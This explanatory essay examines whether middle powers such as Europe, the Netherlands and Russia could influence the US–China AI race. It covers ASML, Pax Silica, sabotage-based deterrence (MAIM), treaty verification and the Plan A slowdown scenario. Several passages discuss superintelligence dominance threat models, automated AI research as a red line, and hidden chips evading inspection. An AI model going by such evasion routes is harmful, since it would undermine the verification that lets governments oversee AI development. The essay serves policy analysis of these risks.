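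A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pmanen, thinks ASML becomes a liability only because the scenario treats AI as a race. A race ranks everyone on one measure, so Europe's large market, skilled workers and industry matter only if they raise its rank. If the contest has several dimensions, a company that both rivals depend on should be Europe's greatest source of leverage. That is a fair criticism of the scenario's outlook, but whether or not AI is a race, the ultimatum requires only that Europe would suffer badly without American AI and couldn't find a good substitute. pmanen also doubts both of these assumptions, which matter more than the race metaphor.

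The main remedy in *Europe 2031* is to build tens of gigawatts of data centres in Europe, together with American companies, in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier AI. It also recommends a small coalition of European and other middle powers. Daan Juijn, one of the people behind the scenario, told Schaefer that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centres, but only if they were on European soil.

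In a Substack critique, Frederike Kaltheuner calculates that the scenario's target for 2031 would require 55 gigawatts of data centre capacity, up from about 2 today. Running continuously, these data centres would use more electricity than Germany did in 2024. The countries in the proposed coalition would also compete for the same chips. Kaltheuner's strongest objection is that in the scenario the United States rations compute in 2029 as a routine response to scarcity, which gives Europe little reason to trust a promise of access.

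Kaltheuner also disputes how much Europe would lose without the best models. Epoch AI estimates that the models just behind the frontier trail it by three to four months on average. If that continues, Europe could run slightly older models that anyone can download, and an American cut-off would do much less harm. In *Europe 2031*, this option disappears because both the United States and China ban open frontier models. Leicht expects the gap to widen even without a ban, because companies can keep their best models for their own research and stop competitors from learning from them. If he is right, American threats to cut Europe off will become more serious over time.

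Other critics object to the direction of the policy. Weiler argues in *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* (2026) that more data centres may not make Europe autonomous while the leading AI companies remain American, and might speed up dangerous AI development. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Schaefer that, because of the safety consequences, Europe shouldn't copy the American approach of "huge, autonomous models". Orlowski, in *Running the Wrong Race*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, says that AI "isn't one race" and wants the EU to build things that others need and can't easily replace, such as industrial AI, chips and photonics, with different member states leading in different fields.

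Data centres would give Europe some protection, since American companies couldn't quickly replace a large share of their capacity. But European businesses would depend on them too, so cutting the power would also hurt Europe. Orlowski's advice would give Europe more than one asset to bargain with, which would make the loss of ASML less disastrous. That alone wouldn't stop Washington from threatening to withhold compute, so Europe would still need models and data centres it could use during a dispute.

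### Pax Silica

In practice, supplier countries have mostly joined the United States. Seven countries, including Japan and South Korea, signed the Pax Silica Declaration when Washington launched the group in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The Netherlands signed on 24 June, during the visit on which Sjoerdsma objected to the MATCH Act. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) says membership will help the country keep its leading role in chips. The EU signed a day later, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

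The declaration resembles a weak version of Davidson's bargain. It covers the supply chain from minerals to frontier models, and its text is reproduced in *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories promise that they "will endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the technologies of the AI economy, which doesn't oblige the United States to share any particular model. The Netherlands and the EU signed while the American order still kept Anthropic's newest models from their citizens. Neither announcement mentions access to models, so if they hoped to get guaranteed access in return for signing, they didn't publicly obtain it.

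Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but acknowledges criticism that it is non-binding and centred on the United States. Brookings also sees benefits, such as protection against Chinese pressure, and recommends that middle powers cooperate within Pax Silica while building some capabilities outside it.

Washington may not allow that. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, which Brookings discusses. The draft describes the declaration as a commitment that countries can't combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target seems to be a Chinese-led AI organisation founded in July, though it doesn't name China. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter. If Washington adopted and enforced that position, Pax Silica members would find it harder to turn to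 China, and perhaps to form their own coalition.

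## Whether other states could stop or bind the two leaders

A country that can't build frontier AI, and would lose too much by withholding chips, might still change the outcome by sabotaging a leader's project or by getting both leaders to accept a treaty. The two-player view assumes that no third state can do either.

### How sabotage could deter a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that sees a rival trying to gain AI dominance threatens to sabotage the project, covertly at first and then openly if the rival continues. The rival holds back because it expects that going ahead would lose its investment and might start a war. The threat is also meant to give states enough leverage to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely only on spies.

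*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this last step circular, because a state can't usefully threaten to punish what it can't see, but under MAIM it gets a proper view only after a threat has succeeded. The essay also quotes Hendrycks's example of a red line, which is thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. Hendrycks expects that stage to last for months, long enough for rivals to notice and interrupt it. MIRI thinks it might go too fast for that.

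Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reduces the argument to three claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China will therefore sabotage American AI development, delaying it by at least six months.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

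Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws two conclusions from these three claims. The descriptive conclusion is that China's threats or actions will prevent the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The normative conclusion is that the safest likely path is for the two countries to advance slowly together while the threat of sabotage remains, and that people should try to bring this about. Delaney gives the first claim a 70% chance and the other two 60% each, which makes the descriptive conclusion about 25% likely.

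Delaney uses China as the example only for simplicity. The same logic applies to any pair of rivals, and Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage because it can't otherwise compete in AI. MAIM's proponents agree, writing in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that Vladimir Putin has "little chance of obtaining the technology first" but wouldn't stand by while the United States gained a monopoly on power.

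### What a third state would need

Much of the debate about MAIM still concerns two countries. MIRI treats the United States and China as the two sides and excludes deterrence by third parties from its analysis. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint instead of threats, but it also starts from the danger that Washington or Beijing will think the other is about to succeed.

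Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that sabotage would be self-defence. If one country's superintelligence threatens everyone, any state, not only China, could claim the same right to self-defence.

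To use that right, a third state would have to detect the project in time and be able to disrupt it. It would also have to survive the retaliation and convince the leader beforehand that it would carry out its threat.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that observing the project is hard even for a superpower, and harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. As MIRI points out, AI developers can't reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model a great deal after its main training. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. Delaney is more optimistic about China's ability to do so, because it has excellent spies and American companies have weak security. Few middle powers have comparable spies. Britain has an advantage because Google DeepMind is based in London, but in *AI 2027*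 the British learn nothing even from a testing agreement with the leading company.

Disruption may also achieve less than MAIM requires. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. If a third state such as France delayed only the American projects, China might win instead. France would therefore have to threaten both leaders, and could then expect both to retaliate.

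A third state also has less to offer in return for restraint. Delaney thinks Washington might back down partly because China would probably agree to limit its own AI development too. Russia and France have no leading project to limit.

### With and without nuclear weapons

Russia comes closest to meeting these conditions. It has a large nuclear arsenal and little to lose in AI, and Washington would probably take its threats seriously. Russia could also complicate the outcome Delaney favours, a bargain in which the United States and China develop superintelligence together. Such a bargain would leave Russia facing two superior powers instead of one. Russia might find this more tolerable than an American monopoly, because the two would restrain each other. But it might feel just as threatened, and then Washington and Beijing would have to include it in the bargain or risk sabotage of their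 joint project.

Britain and France are nuclear-armed middle powers, but they are also American allies. Delaney argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon an opponent has. If that is also true of the smaller British and French arsenals, both countries could still deter an invasion after the United States had built superintelligence, and would have less need for sabotage. They would also expect better treatment from a dominant United States than China would, so the first of Delaney's three claims is weaker for them.

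Nuclear weapons wouldn't protect France or Britain from milder retaliation. The United States could withhold intelligence, trade or access to AI, and neither country could plausibly respond with a nuclear threat. Britain is particularly vulnerable because its submarines carry American-made missiles. An American president would have good reason to doubt that either ally would risk such retaliation to delay an AI project by a few months.

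The Netherlands, Japan and Canada have no nuclear weapons and depend on the United States for their defence, so threats of sabotage from them would be even less believable. MIRI recommends moving the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which might suit these countries better. Outsiders can monitor both more easily than progress inside a laboratory, and supplier countries already know a good deal about who buys their machines and chips. They could respond to a violation by refusing to sell, which is legal and doesn't start a war, although it would expose them to the same American pressure that has kept the Dutch from using ASML as a weapon.

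The premise that other states could not stop the two leaders by force seems roughly right for middle powers but doubtful for Russia. A defender of the two-player view could answer that Russia would only be deciding whether the US or China wins, but that answer leaves out the case where Russia forces both to stop and neither wins.

### Why two signatures may not be enough

Negotiators have good reasons to start with two countries. Scher and colleagues would put their proposed treaty under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Each additional government with a veto would make the treaty slower to change. That delay matters because rules that are strict today could be too lax in a few years, as better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute. The treaty would also let American and Chinese officials check compliance themselves,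 which is easier to arrange for two governments than for thirty.

But Scher and colleagues also say that a halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. So a third country could overtake the United States and China if both stopped for long enough, even though they may be the only two able to win while both are racing.

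Enforcement would need many governments. The treaty would forbid any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a university could own that many. To find illegal groups of chips, Scher and colleagues rely partly on police and intelligence agencies in the member countries. They also want to track new chips through the supply chain and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

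They expect nearly every country to join eventually. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure, while reluctant states might face sanctions. The council could also admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", which could include the Netherlands or Taiwan. But the two founders would presumably decide whether to admit them.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, set out its recommendation in *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan calls for a deal "between all major world powers", according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China.

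Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed to the new scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A*, where he stresses that the opinions are his own. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate nearly all the existing ones, and move the chips to licensed data centres that inspectors from both countries can enter. From the early 2030s, they let AI improve at the same controlled pace in both countries. In the mid-2030s, they pause AI development when AIs reach about the level of the most gifted humans, and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

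At some point the two governments bring in all the other countries as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". These countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. They also help monitor the special economic zones where AI-driven industry grows fastest. Alexander says their participation "isn't strictly necessary", because they can't do much with AI, but considers it a nice gesture.

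The blogger ignacyr complains in *Why Europe Must Build Sovereign AI Or Risk Irrelevance* that Europe's role in Plan A is "close to non-existent" and that two countries decide what the rest must accept. This is a fair description of who makes the decisions, since Europe would have very little say over when AI development speeds up or stops. But Europe would gain more technology and money than the complaint suggests. According to Buteau in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the plan would make AI research public and allow many countries and companies to catch up near the frontier. A European laboratory might end up much closer to the leaders than it would in an unrestricted race.

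Alexander's claim that other countries needn't join is harder to defend. He expects inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and treats a secret Chinese project using such chips as one of the main reasons the slowdown can't last indefinitely. Dean projects that owners outside the United States and China will hold 5% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027. That is more than three times what China would have hidden, even if it hid 1.5% of the whole world's supply rather than of its own. The 5% would be spread over many owners, but a government outside the deal wouldn't have to hide its chips and could gather them in one place.

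The two leaders could stop the sale of new chips to such a country, but only with the suppliers' help. Alexander doesn't expect this to be difficult. He writes that the relevant companies and factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The Dutch response to American pressure partly supports him. Plan A would demand more of Taiwan, though. The United States and China would both help audit the chip factories, so Taiwan would have to let in inspectors from the government that threatens to invade it.

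Friedman makes this objection more broadly in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Plan A describes worldwide participation as "surprisingly easy". Friedman answers that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. The same is true of countries that host data centres. Plan A would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could easily destroy them if the deal broke down. Friedman objects that this treats the hosts merely as convenient locations. Canada would be accepting a military target on its soil, and its government might well refuse.

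Other countries would also suffer if the two leaders fell out. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on LessWrong, warns that either government could use the arrangement to cripple the other's economy. China might destroy everyone's compute if it thought the United States would lose more. Countries that relied on the shared AIs would then lose them too, without having had a vote in the decision.

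A two-country deal may still be the right way to begin. Friedman reports that Plan A gives itself only a 3–15% chance of happening, and puts the chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Adding twenty governments to the first negotiation could make a deal even less likely, but leaving them out could raise the risk of collapse or impairment, since suppliers and hosts would have less reason to keep a bargain they hadn't helped to write. Friedman would start with narrower obligations, limited inspections and a third party to settle disputes, a role a middle power could fill.

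### Middle powers acting first

A reader of the AI Futures Project blog pointed its writers to a proposal in which middle powers sign a treaty against superintelligence before either superpower agrees to anything. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and stop buying AI services from them. If an outsider crosses agreed red lines in AI research, all the members respond together, with penalties that rise from stricter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. Acting together also spreads any retaliation over the whole group, a protection the Dutch lack when they face Washington alone.

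The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Leicht would like a group of allies to build a frontier model together. These allies produce roughly 30% of world GDP at market prices, so the economic threshold looks achievable, but they have only about a tenth of the world's people. To reach the population threshold, they would need India or several other large countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. These countries may care more about getting cheap AI than about stopping superintelligence.

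The hope is that pressure on the superpowers would grow as more states joined, until either the United States or China could badly weaken the other by joining, and the one left outside would have to follow. Whether this would work depends on timing. Early in the race, the loss of trade and chipmaking equipment might be enough to change a superpower's mind. Later, a government that believed it was a year from superintelligence might accept enormous temporary losses, as the proposal recognises.

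Disagreement among the middle powers is a more immediate problem. As with a joint frontier model, each could hope to get better terms by dealing with Washington separately. Each would also benefit from a halt even if it did not share the cost of the sanctions. A rule committing all members to act together would help, but a government could still refuse to sign, or withdraw later when it had to bear the costs.

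Events since the start of 2026 don't suggest that such a coalition is near. In January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together in a speech in Davos. In June, 35 countries signed a joint declaration on AI, as reported in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). But they signed it in Washington as part of an American initiative, and it was about the opportunities of AI.
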